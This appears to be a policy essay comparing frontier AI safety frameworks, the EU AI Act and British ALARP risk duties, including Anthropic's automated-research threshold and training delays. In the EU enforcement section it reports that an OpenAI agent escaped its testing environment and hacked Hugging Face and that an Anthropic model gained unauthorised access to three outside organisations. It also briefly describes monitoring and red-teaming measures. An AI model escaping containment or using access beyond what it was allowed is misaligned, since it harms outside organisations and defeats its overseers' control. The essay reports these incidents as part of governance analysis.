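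Stelling and colleagues give two reasons why an explicit risk tolerance matters. A company without one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily see what that level is. Outsiders also have no fixed baseline for measuring the change when the company later weakens its standards. Some frameworks had become weaker or less specific between versions without a clear justification.

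The frameworks were similarly vague about important decisions. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final decision. They also tended to promise to develop mitigations later instead of naming them in advance. This vagueness has legal consequences, because a Californian law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A court would find it much harder to decide whether a company minimised a risk "sufficiently" than whether it published a report on time.

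The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, and they involve subjective judgement. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, so its 34% score applies to a policy no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since their benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice.

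Even Stelling and colleagues' demanding benchmark centres on a limit. They want a company to set a risk tolerance, find measurable signs of danger, and specify safeguards strong enough to keep the remaining risk below that tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues summarise conventional risk management in much the same way, with mitigation continuing "until acceptability is reached". Developers are therefore not the only ones who let mitigation stop once risk is acceptable.

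### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Several developers also judge their models partly by comparing them with other models. The Berkeley researchers' warning about marginal risk applies here, because a baseline of competitors' newest models rises whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous one.

Suppose that the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 in 20,000 a year with the models already on the market, and that each new release raises it by 20%. Each company reports only a modest increase over what was already available. After one release the chance is about 1 in 16,700. After four it is about 1 in 9,600, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier examples, and after 12 it is about 1 in 2,200. If the company making the fourth release measured against the original baseline instead, it would report that the risk had roughly doubled.

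Safeguards can weaken in the same way. If a company's filters stop 95% of attacks and a rival's stop only 91%, the company can argue that relaxing its filters to match would make little difference, because determined attackers will use the rival's model anyway. The rival can make the same argument about another company with even weaker filters. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively.

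OpenAI began allowing such comparisons in April 2025. Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's conditions included publicly acknowledging the change and first judging that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The second condition is weaker than it appears because the rival's release has already increased that risk.

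The reasoning behind marginal risk has some merit. If a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere, withholding one more model may protect nobody and would deprive the public of its benefits. Anthropic's argument about collective action is a version of this. British regulators, however, do not let a nuclear operator count risks outside its own undertaking, so an operator could not excuse a missing safeguard by pointing to a worse plant nearby. That rule is easier to defend for power stations than for AI models, because closing a power station does not move its hazards to another, while a user turned away by one AI company can go to the next.

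Anthropic's current policy lets the company argue that a model adds little to the risk from the industry as a whole, but the company must still acknowledge when it thinks the model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and relies on this marginal argument to go ahead, it must explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. These rules make it harder for the industry's baseline risk to rise unnoticed, but they don't limit how far it can rise.

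Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management. In the conventional process they describe, an organisation first fixes its criteria for acceptable risk and later compares its risk with those "pre-established criteria". Marginal comparisons depart from this process when a company uses its competitors' latest models as the baseline, because those competitors can then change the criteria after the process has begun.

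### Anthropic meets a threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic provided a practical test of such a framework. Its threshold for automated research can be met either by a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines the latter as a doubling of the rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. If normal progress multiplied the effective scale of AI training by nine in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). For the acceleration to count, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

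Anthropic had been close to this threshold for months. In its August report, it estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, an evaluation group with access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

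METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, and it called the line an "early warning threshold". That term fits better than "intolerable", because a company can cross the line without running a risk that anyone considers intolerable. The difference between 1.97 and 2 determines which obligations apply, even though it has practically no effect on the danger.

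On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

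Basing the decision on expectations makes sense for an early warning. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But expectations are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR reported that redactions kept it from sharing the forecasts it had seen.

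Under its policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the following measures:

- ambitious research projects on securing its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems
- systematic tests of its models' alignment, partly by examining their internal workings
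- internal testers who are better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public reward schemes together
- Risk Reports on progress in each of these areas, with external review

Some of this work began long before the November finding, and Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. After the finding, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. It is unclear whether the finding makes external review of the next Risk Report compulsory. That rule applies to a heavily redacted report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The company had just declined to conclude that Mythos 5.2 had done so.

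Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Its policy requires a delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither situation applies if some rivals are close behind and have weaker safeguards.

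Anthropic delayed anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay on 30 November that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said the main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness suggests that Anthropic lacked the clear lead that would have made a delay compulsory.

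The essay covered two other delays. Anthropic had held back the general release of new models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei described these delays as costly. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) partly merged them with the postponed training.

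In each case a developer gave up time and money to reduce a risk further, which is what an ALARP duty is meant to produce, but Anthropic decided for itself how much to give up. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but an outsider cannot apply that test. An inspector enforcing ALARP would ask what another month of work could achieve and whether its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

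A smaller measure in the same essay drew sharper criticism. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Amodei presented the wait as a first small step. Anthropic's framework provides no basis for settling the disagreement, because it has no standard for how long a wait should be.

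## Has European law filled the middle region?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most developed binding law on frontier AI, and two parts of it are relevant to the middle region. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. The code is stricter than the Seoul commitments, but it relies mostly on a single threshold. Article 9 of the Act requires companies that supply AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring, to reduce risk as far as they technically can. This is closer to the British duty, but it does not apply until December 2027 and does not make clear when a company may stop reducing risk.

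### How a developer decides that a risk is acceptable

The code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four dangers that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Signatories must also look for other dangers, and they estimate the probability and severity of each danger, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate".

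For each of the four dangers, the developer then defines a series of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though they may also include other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The developer describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and explains why its use of the tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable.

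The code's several tiers do not create a middle region, because none of them has its own rule. They only inform a single decision about whether the risk is acceptable. The developer chooses where the tiers lie, and the code contains no figures. Unlike the Seoul companies, signatories must give an unredacted copy of their framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

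The developer must also build in a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, testers fail to bring out everything it can do, or users get around its safeguards.

Suppose the company in the earlier examples keeps its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and its margin requires the estimated risk to be no higher than 1 in 15,000. Its model passes at 1 in 20,000, so the company may proceed without the identity checks that would halve the risk, even though the checks are worth more than they cost. If a wider margin required 1 in 30,000, the company would need the checks or something equally effective, whatever they cost. Even the first margin would rule out relaxing the filters to save money, which the Seoul commitments would have allowed, because the risk would rise to about 1 in 11,000.

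A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict, withdraw or recall it where necessary. The Seoul companies did not mention recalls or name the region below their thresholds. The code calls that region "acceptable", whereas HSE called its middle region "tolerable".

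### What "appropriate" and "state of the art" add

A duty to keep reducing an acceptable risk would have to come from the code's other provisions. The table goes through the main candidates.

| Provision | What the developer must do | Effect once the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment (Measure 1.2) | Add safeguards if the risk is not acceptable | None |
| Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Use "appropriate" safeguards that withstand attack | Keep the safeguards that make the risk acceptable |
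| Security mitigations (Measure 6.2) | Adopt a list of protections or equivalents | A fixed minimum still applies |
| Framework updates (Measure 1.3) | Keep the framework at least state of the art | The line itself may have to become stricter |
| Report to the AI Office (Measure 7.2) | Justify why the risk is acceptable | No need to explain why it rejected a safeguard |
| Opening principles (recital a) | Often adopt at least the state of the art | Possibly a continuing duty |

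The best evidence for a continuing duty is in the opening principles. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Taken alone, this principle would be more demanding than ALARP, because ruling out a risk is much harder than making it acceptable and the principle does not mention cost.

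The binding measures give it a narrower effect. They require state-of-the-art frameworks, model tests, risk modelling and risk estimates, which mostly concern how well a developer understands the danger. Safeguards need only be "appropriate", meaning suitable and necessary for their intended purpose, which under the code is to ensure that the risks are acceptable. Once a risk is acceptable, a safeguard that would reduce it further is hard to describe as necessary for that purpose.

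The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The final version dropped the second draft's rule on mitigating risk below the unacceptable level, so the only remaining ground for not proceeding is that the risk is not acceptable or soon won't be.

Two provisions have some effect below the line. One is the list of security measures, which resembles relevant good practice because a developer cannot skip them by calculating that theft is unlikely. At a minimum, the measures must protect against insiders and against outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. But the duty follows the reasoning behind marginal risk and lapses if anyone, including a competitor, publishes the weights of a more capable model.

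The other is the duty to keep the framework itself at least state of the art, with a review at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The framework contains the developer's criteria for acceptable risk, so if the field adopts stricter criteria, the developer should follow. This could reduce risk over time, much as a threshold that tightened on a schedule would. But it works by lowering the threshold, so a developer already below the new one would again have nothing more to do.

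The code also has a principle of proportionality, under which lower risks need less scrutiny and documentation. Unlike ALARP, it does not require anyone to compare the cost of a safeguard with the risk it would remove. In its report to the AI Office, a developer describes its safeguards and their limitations, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, and lists the conditions under which it would no longer be acceptable. Unlike a British operator, the developer does not have to justify leaving out a further measure.

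The chapter therefore still draws a single line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, but applies it more strictly. It adds a safety margin, a regulator and some pressure to tighten the criteria, but no general duty to reduce a risk that the developer has justifiably called acceptable. A court or the AI Office could still interpret the chapter more broadly, because signatories agree to read the code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

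### A voluntary code with a binding duty behind it

Signing the code is voluntary, but the obligations it helps developers meet, in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, apply whether or not they sign. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the European Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 confirming that the code meets the requirements of those articles. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to the code. Other companies must show compliance in another way. Adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had followed the code and still broken the law.

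Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, require a developer to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

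The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. By October the Commission was also looking into two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office reportedly judged insufficient.

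These cases may show what the Act covers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing, and lawyers told reporters that its research exemption covers testing. The code applies throughout a model's life, including development before release. If the lawyers are right, signatories have promised to manage risks at a stage where the AI Office may be unable to penalise them for failing to do so.

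In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how they had changed their safety practices since the incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from three non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted it to build the capacity to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding obligations depend on their own declarations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by one of those organisations, Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

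The AI Office formally has much of the power that a regulator would need to enforce ALARP, including the power to require mitigation. It is less clear that the Office could use that power against a developer whose risk is acceptable under the code but who has left out a cheap, useful safeguard.

### Article 9 and the high-risk systems

The Act's other rules sort AI systems by how people use them. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine "unacceptable" practices, such as social scoring. The next level is "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assisting in surgery. The Act places few or no obligations on systems with limited or minimal risk.

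The levels are categories of use, so making a recruitment tool safer does not generally move it into a lower level. They still resemble the British triangle, with high-risk systems in the middle region, and the comparison is worthwhile because Article 9 sets how far the provider of a high-risk system must reduce its risks.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required providers to judge the residual risk acceptable and to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the phrase to European rules on medical devices, which define it as reducing risk as far as possible without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission left that definition out of its AI proposal.

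The omission mattered because the Commission had previously interpreted "as far as possible" strictly. In 2010 it objected to an international standard for medical devices that treated the phrase as similar to ALARP. A revised European version then ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. One piece of industry advice was to keep any cost analysis in a separate document.

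The EU's two legislative bodies proposed different ways to soften the AI rule. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted it to cover only risks that a provider could "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It also wanted to include only the risks most likely to occur, a limit poorly suited to rare disasters. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", "reasonably" judge the remaining risk acceptable, and weigh safety measures against a system's benefits.

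The Act as adopted has Parliament's test of technical feasibility in Article 9(5) and keeps the Council's limit, in Article 9(3), to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. The remaining risk must still be judged acceptable, but the word "reasonably" no longer qualifies that judgement. The legislators did not adopt ALARP or any other explicit test of cost.

Article 9 therefore limits the remaining risk and separately requires the provider to reduce it, two elements that the Seoul commitments and the code do not clearly combine. Suppose a provider could halve the errors of its recruitment tool by collecting new data, but the data would cost ten times the revenue it expects from the product. The improvement is technically feasible, so on a literal reading the provider must make it or withdraw the tool. ALARP would excuse the provider if the cost were grossly disproportionate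 to the benefit. Under the adopted text, the provider would probably have to argue that the errors are not a risk it can "reasonably" reduce, and the Act does not define that word.

The duty applies to particular uses, so it does not cover the danger of a general-purpose model helping someone build a weapon. European law therefore imposes a clearer duty to keep reducing risk for recruitment software than for the most capable models.

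### Would ALARP have been better?

Before legislators settled the text, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that "as far as possible" would be less strict than it sounds. A provider can always take one more precaution, so it needs some reason to stop. In practice it would cite the state of the art, as medical device manufacturers do. The Commission's draft request for AI standards defined "state of the art" as a "developed stage of technical capability", which need not include the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this meant something like current good practice in industry. The code for general-purpose models later defined the term in almost the opposite way, as the forefront that goes beyond best practice.

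If industry practice decides where precautions end, the largest companies have great influence over that limit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept, for reasons they considered purely commercial. The other main influence would be technical standards bodies, whose members come mostly from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think a rule that seemed to exclude cost would leave companies to make judgements about it privately.

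They recommended ALARP as a possible compromise. Its gross disproportion test gives the provider a justifiable point at which to stop reducing risk, while still favouring safety over cost. They also thought ALARP suited AI because the required disproportion can grow with the risk, which matters for unlikely but very severe harms.

They took especially seriously the objection that engineers applying ALARP have to weigh people's rights and safety against money before anyone has used the system, and that their employer profits if they resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. "As far as possible" at least signals that cost is no excuse. The objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear power, because a British nuclear operator has to persuade an inspector, while most providers of high-risk AI systems were expected to certify their own compliance, as a provider of recruitment software might. Much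 of the harm would also be discrimination, which is harder to value than a small change in the chance of death.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino answered that regulators should guide these judgements and that the people affected should take part in them. They were defending ALARP, but also describing a condition for it to work. Their criticism of the alternative still holds. An engineer has to stop reducing risk at some point and makes the same judgement under either rule, but under ALARP the engineer has to write it down.

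"Technically feasible" does not resolve the dispute. It avoids the history of strict interpretation behind "as far as possible", but Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that Parliament's phrase would be practicable only if other references to reasonableness in Article 9 limited it. The adopted text kept only some of those references. Harmonised standards, which providers can follow to show compliance, could specify when a further measure is no longer required. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to the high-risk rules that was conditional on whether such standards were ready, according to Lawfare. The legislators then fixed the dates at 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until the rules apply, no provider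 has to show a regulator that it has reduced a risk as far as Article 9 requires.

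## Why was the middle region left largely unspecified?

No official, company employee or adviser appears to have explained why the Seoul commitments contain no duty to reduce risk below the intolerable threshold. There is also no public record of drafts, like the one European legislators left, showing how far each side wanted companies to reduce risk. Any explanation is therefore an inference. The best-supported one is that the companies promised what several of them were already doing, under policies designed to spare less capable models from burdensome safeguards. But the idea of such a duty was available, since the British government had mentioned ALARP in a paper on frontier AI seven months earlier.

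### What the participants have said

The UK Government announced the commitments with statements from about 25 ministers, executives and researchers. None of the statements describes the drafting or explains why the commitments use the word "intolerable". Anna Makanju of OpenAI came closest when she called the commitments a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". David Zapolsky of Amazon saw them as the culmination of several years' work on global norms. Both statements suggest continuity with earlier policies, but neither mentions what the drafters left out.

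GovAI, a research organisation then based in Oxford, was well placed to know more. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that some of its staff spent time that year working in the British technology department and the AI Security Institute, and that GovAI attended the Seoul summit. The report's account of this policy work doesn't mention any role in writing the commitments.

There is better evidence about the policies that preceded Seoul. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea behind them in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it. He has since explained the policies' purpose in two long essays, though neither covers the drafting in Seoul. He has a stake in the subject because he is married to Anthropic's president, joined the company in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy.

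### Inheritance from earlier policies

METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write the first "responsible scaling policy" and set out the idea in September 2023. On 27 October, days before the Bletchley summit, other companies published their safety policies at the British technology secretary's request. In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), the UK government called responsible capability scaling "a new framework for managing frontier AI risk" that several companies were already using. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three signatories that had detailed policies before Seoul.

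If the drafters worked from these documents, the commitments should share their structure and omissions. The commitments' structure is very close to that of the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of possible safety practices released on the same day as the companies' policies.

| Step | UK paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Before development and deployment, then throughout a model's life | Throughout a model's life, including before deployment |
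| Set thresholds | In advance, consulting outsiders such as governments | With input from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate |
| Add safeguards | Commit in advance to specific ones at each threshold | Explain how the company will choose and apply them |
| Stop | Prepare to pause if the agreed safeguards are not in place | Do not develop or deploy if no safeguards can keep risk below the threshold |
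| Accept the residual risk | Companies may use a test, such as ALARP | Risk must stay below the threshold |

Some of the wording matches too. The UK government suggested that companies report "how, if at all, third parties are involved" in managing risk, and the Seoul companies promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part. The Seoul list of best practices also covers all six processes that, according to the UK paper, many leading companies had accepted in July 2023.

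The last row of the table shows the most important difference. The UK government wrote that tests for accepting risk were standard in many other fields and could be useful for AI. For example, it said a company might accept a risk only if it had reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, had therefore already connected ALARP with frontier AI. The only test of residual risk that remained in the Seoul commitments was the threshold itself.

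This was a single sentence in a long paper, and the government stressed that it was not recommending or requiring any particular set of practices. The sentence also appears in a passage about models that have reached a threshold, so it does not clearly extend to models below the lowest threshold. Nothing public shows whether the drafters considered the test and rejected it or overlooked it.

The companies' own policies had no such test. OpenAI relied on its "medium risk" limit, which applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. Anthropic used a series of safety levels loosely modelled on the rules for handling dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards, so even Anthropic's less capable models had some, including an acceptable use policy and a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. But Anthropic only had to put the required safeguards in place at each level, without having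 to keep looking for better ones.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains why policies of this kind placed few requirements on less capable models. In his example, a developer must act if a model's guidance would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer must then ensure that determined users reliably fail to get this help and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. Karnofsky presents it as an advantage that the rule would reduce risk "without affecting models lacking the tripwire capability".

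An ALARP duty would affect those models, so the lack of a continuing duty below the line was a deliberate feature of the approach, at least as Karnofsky described it four months after Seoul. The Seoul drafters may have kept this feature for the same reason. That is only an inference, but observers at the time did see the commitments as an extension of the earlier policies. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post responding to the announcement, summarised them by saying that the companies "commit to make responsible scaling policies".

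### No scale below the threshold

Another possible explanation is that nobody could measure risk well enough to require companies to reduce it. A capability threshold shows whether a model can do something dangerous, but reveals little about how much risk a model below the threshold poses.

Karnofsky's account of testing explains why the middle region was left largely unspecified. The ideal experiment would ask novices to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, which is impossible. Developers mostly use much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, so the tests can show that it is well short of the threshold, but not how far one model's risk exceeds another's.

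Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance that an attacker succeeds, and one model gives an attacker a 2% chance while another gives 8%. An easy test may show only that both are below the threshold. If a new safeguard cut the second model's figure to 4%, the result would be the same. Neither the company nor a critic could show from this test whether the safeguard was worth adding or whether leaving it out was unreasonable.

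People working on these policies acknowledged that the science of measuring AI risk was still immature. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the science of evaluating models was too new for predefined tests to detect every identified risk reliably. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had declared how much risk it was willing to accept, and that there was no standard scientific method for measuring catastrophic risk from AI. In Seoul, the companies said their approaches might change because of the "evolving state of the science".

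The difficulty persisted in May 2025, when Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its model helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He calls this a "grey zone" and considers it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line" that a company would clearly cross. Unlike the British middle region, the grey zone is a range of uncertainty rather than a level of risk, but a company in it must similarly decide how much to spend on safety, without knowing whether the danger is serious.

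The difficulty of measuring risk helps explain why the Seoul commitments contain no numbers, but it is a weaker explanation for why they contain no duty to reduce risk in the middle region. A company must also estimate residual risk to keep it below a threshold, and the companies promised to do that anyway. ALARP need not depend on numbers either. British operators usually meet it by following good practice, and the UK government wrote that tests for accepting risk could be "quantitative or qualitative" just before it gave ALARP as an example. The companies could have promised to adopt any safeguard that was cheap and clearly useful, which would rarely require them to estimate a probability.

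### Nobody to judge what is reasonable

In Britain, inspectors and courts can reject an operator's view of what is reasonably practicable, but nobody in Seoul had that power over the companies. Ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* describes the network's job as sharing research, testing methods, guidance and information about incidents. The network had no role in ruling on a company's safeguards. The British paper of 2023 had also left companies to decide which practices applied to them.

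The lack of a judge probably doesn't explain why the drafters left out "reasonably practicable", because they included other standards that also need a judge. The commitments refer to "adequately mitigated" risks and "sufficient resources", and include a proportionality test for publication. Each company applies these standards to itself, and could have applied "reasonably practicable" in the same way.

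The European code of practice is evidence against this explanation. Its drafters knew that the AI Office would oversee developers but still dropped the rule on mitigating risk that was already below the unacceptable level, so having a regulator was not enough to secure that duty. An ALARP promise would probably have achieved little in Seoul without a regulator, but that is weaker evidence that the drafters left the promise out for lack of one.

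### A promise that 16 companies could sign

A rule against extreme outcomes may also have been easier to agree on than a rule about how much to spend on safety. Karnofsky describes conditional commitments as an appealing compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who think they may never arrive. Both groups can sign the same document without settling their disagreement, because the first expects it to require important safeguards before long and the second expects to do little more than run tests.

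An ALARP duty would make that compromise much harder. It would immediately require every company to justify its spending on safety, even those that thought their current models were harmless. The companies would have to agree on how serious the risk was, or at least on how to value reducing it.

The signatories also had different business models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used his statement on the commitments to promote Llama 3, the company's latest open-source model. An obvious way for a company that publishes its model weights to reduce risk is to keep them private. Under ALARP, Meta might have had to show for each new model that this sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. With a threshold, Meta could postpone that argument until a model became dangerous enough. Karnofsky thinks some catastrophic risks may justify stricter security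 for closed models without justifying the loss of open ones, so even people who took the risks seriously could disagree about whether developers should keep weights private.

The main difficulty with this explanation is that the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in an extreme case, which sounds far more burdensome than an ALARP duty. But that promise would restrict a company only in such a case, and the company itself would decide whether the case had arisen. An ALARP duty would impose burdens from the start. Still, "reasonably practicable" is flexible, and companies willing to promise "adequate" mitigation might have accepted an ALARP duty too.

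An earlier draft with a stronger rule, and a record of who objected to it, would settle why the middle region was left largely unspecified. No such draft appears to be public, and there is no sign that anyone proposed an ALARP duty in the negotiations. Karnofsky's account shows that conditional promises help parties reach agreement, but it doesn't show that anyone in Seoul chose this one to avoid a dispute over ALARP.

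### Nine months to Paris

The organisers had only six months between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the companies then had less than nine months to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit. The ministers openly postponed their work on thresholds. The drafters may therefore have intended to fill in the middle region later.

If the Seoul commitments left the middle region for later, they should have listed it among the unfinished tasks, but the work they planned was about thresholds and how to stay below them.

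Later work on the frameworks kept much the same focus on a limit, even after specialists had had some time to work on the details. In November 2024, GovAI and the AI Security Institute held a conference on the frameworks for 100 people from the signatory companies, universities and civil society, with presentations on 51 papers. GovAI describes the frameworks as setting thresholds beyond which risks would be unacceptable, along with policies for staying below them.

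After Seoul, Britain elected a new government in July 2024 and the United States a new president in November. GovAI's director wrote in early 2025 that new policymakers in both countries were still working out their approach to AI. The summits' agenda also broadened, and their name changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris. These changes may help explain why governments did not add to the wording the companies had agreed in May 2024, but they came too late to explain the wording itself.

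### The case for leaving it out

The omission may also have been sensible. In his 2024 essay, Karnofsky described work on these commitments as "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He thought governments could encourage companies to write their own commitments, but that it was probably too early to prescribe specific ones. Companies would spend a year or two trying things out, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulators could then require whatever had proved practical. The Federation of American Scientists also worried that if precise thresholds were set too early, developers might "check the boxes" on rules that soon became obsolete instead of using their judgement.

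Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. In his 2026 essay, Karnofsky writes that the company's policy led it to focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He also credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, though he is unsure whether this was worth the effort. If a 2024 rule had required every developer to follow Anthropic's priorities, the whole industry might have repeated any mistakes in them.

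These examples count most strongly against a fixed list of safeguards. Under ALARP, a company could replace one security measure with another that reduced the risk at least as much. But a regulator applying ALARP also relies on established good practice, and in 2024 the little that existed came largely from a few leading companies. A regulator that adopted their methods would have put the burden of proof on anyone proposing better ones, so ALARP could also have entrenched poor safeguards, though less rigidly than a list.

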